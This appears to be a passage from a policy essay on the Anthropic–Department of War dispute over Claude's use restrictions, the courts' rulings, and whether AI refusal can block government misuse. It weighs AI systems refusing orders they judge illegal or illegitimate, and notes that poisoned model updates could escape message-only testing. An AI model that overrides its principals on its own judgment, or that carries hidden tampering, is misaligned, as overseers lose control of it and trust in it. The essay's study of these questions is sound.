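Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be catastrophic. It also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

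The department's main reason was that a private company should not have a veto over the armed forces. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to request exceptions. The objection has some force, because if an army can't act without a company's permission, the company's leaders hold a power that nobody elected them to hold.

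At the same meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The designation became formal on 3 March. A day later, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

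OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the day of the break, reportedly including a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. Hegseth had instructed officials in January to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by September. Users of Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier, and according to Michael they preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

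The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It added that the department was free to choose another supplier. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms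 (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree. The court had not yet decided in late November, so the second designation still stood.

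### Did the refusal block a use or move it?

Because of Anthropic's refusal, the department moved most of its classified AI work to other companies in about seven months. The public facts don't establish that the department wanted AI for either of the prohibited uses (mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control), or that it has since used another company's models for them. It may have objected only to the principle of a supplier setting limits.

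If the department did want those uses, one company's refusal would have delayed them but probably not prevented them. The replacements were close substitutes, and displacement is greatest when substitutes are close. The refusal still inconvenienced the department, which had to replace systems it had praised. It also made the disagreement public and put both sides' reasons before judges. A plotter would dislike that exposure more than a department that believes it is acting lawfully.

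Refusal blocks a use of AI only if every supplier capable of it refuses. Suppose a government can choose among four suppliers and each has an 80% chance of refusing a particular order, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8^4, or about 41%. With two suppliers it would be 64%.

This puts two sensible safeguards in conflict. Forethought wants armies to use several providers' systems, so that one company's secret loyalty or software flaw can't affect the whole force. Michael wanted several suppliers in order to keep up with whichever model was best. But a government with several suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses. A law that applied the same limits to all suppliers would remove the conflict, because the army could use several systems without being able to switch to an obedient one. However, such laws often exempt the military. Constantin points out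 that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so a European supplier that refused would have only its contract to rely on.

The dispute was also about a company's refusal, not an AI system's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions on the department were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how officials used Claude, and couldn't alter it or switch it off once it was running on their systems. If an official had broken the contract, the only thing that might have stopped them was Claude's training.

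In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work. Nobody did anything wrong, and the agency had good reasons to ask. But the incident shows that a refusal built into a model lasts only as long as the supplier is willing to keep it, and a government can put pressure on the supplier.

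A presidential memo issued in June requires suppliers to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the military depends on. This protects soldiers from a company that might sabotage its own product, but it could also keep a company from adding a refusal after it learns that officials are misusing a model.

The department's fears overlap with the worry about secret loyalties. It first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't, government lawyers argued that the company might deliver a poisoned update. Marks and colleagues' experiment suggests that a customer who tests a model only by sending it messages could miss such tampering. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If poisoned updates are a serious danger, the department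 needs to audit the companies that replaced Anthropic just as thoroughly.

Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google also objected, filing a brief in support of Anthropic in the appeals court, according to Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This didn't stop the department from switching. A largely automated company would have few employees who could object.

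### When the law is disputed or changes

On paper, "all lawful uses" sets the same limit as law-following AI. Under the department's terms, its own officials and lawyers decide what the law permits, but a law-following AI system can refuse an order that it judges to be illegal, whatever the officials think.

It can be hard to judge whether an order is lawful. Within a month, two courts reached opposite conclusions about closely related measures against the same company. If the department had told a law-following AI in September to remove Claude from contractors' systems, the AI would have had respectable legal arguments both for obeying and for refusing. An AI that refused every order of doubtful legality would halt much of government, while one that refused only clearly criminal orders would allow almost anything that a president's lawyers could defend. Waiting for the courts would also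 be risky, since the Anthropic case had already lasted more than eight months and a power grab might take days.

A reasonable compromise is for AI systems to refuse clear crimes and refer doubtful orders to somebody outside the chain of command, such as a judge or an inspector. This would protect a country only while that person remained independent, because a president who had already replaced the judges would get doubtful orders approved.

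Leaders can also change the law. Turkey's government obtained new powers over the courts through votes and a referendum, and a law-following AI in its justice ministry would have had to apply the new rules. It could still have refused to falsify a result or imprison someone without charge. So law-following AI works better against a sudden, openly illegal seizure of power than against the slow kind that Bermeo describes.

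A plan can also be entirely lawful, as one based on economic dominance might be. Anthropic's constitution is meant to cover such cases by using legitimacy instead of legality as the test. But a broader standard gives more power to whoever writes it. A company that trains its models to refuse lawful orders it considers illegitimate is making political decisions for all its customers, which is close to what the department accused Anthropic of doing. Legislatures could address this by setting the few limits that go beyond existing law, such as limits on surveillance, so that neither a company nor a president could decide them alone.

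None of this restrains a model that never learned to refuse, or an open-weight model whose user has removed its refusals. Since a president can do a lot with a model that is a few months old, the executive misuse route may stay open. If it does, refusal loses most of its value, like the broad safeguard that missed the same route in the earlier four-route example. Requiring government agencies to use only AI systems that have passed an independent test of refusal could restore much of that value, even though the rule acts on a single route.
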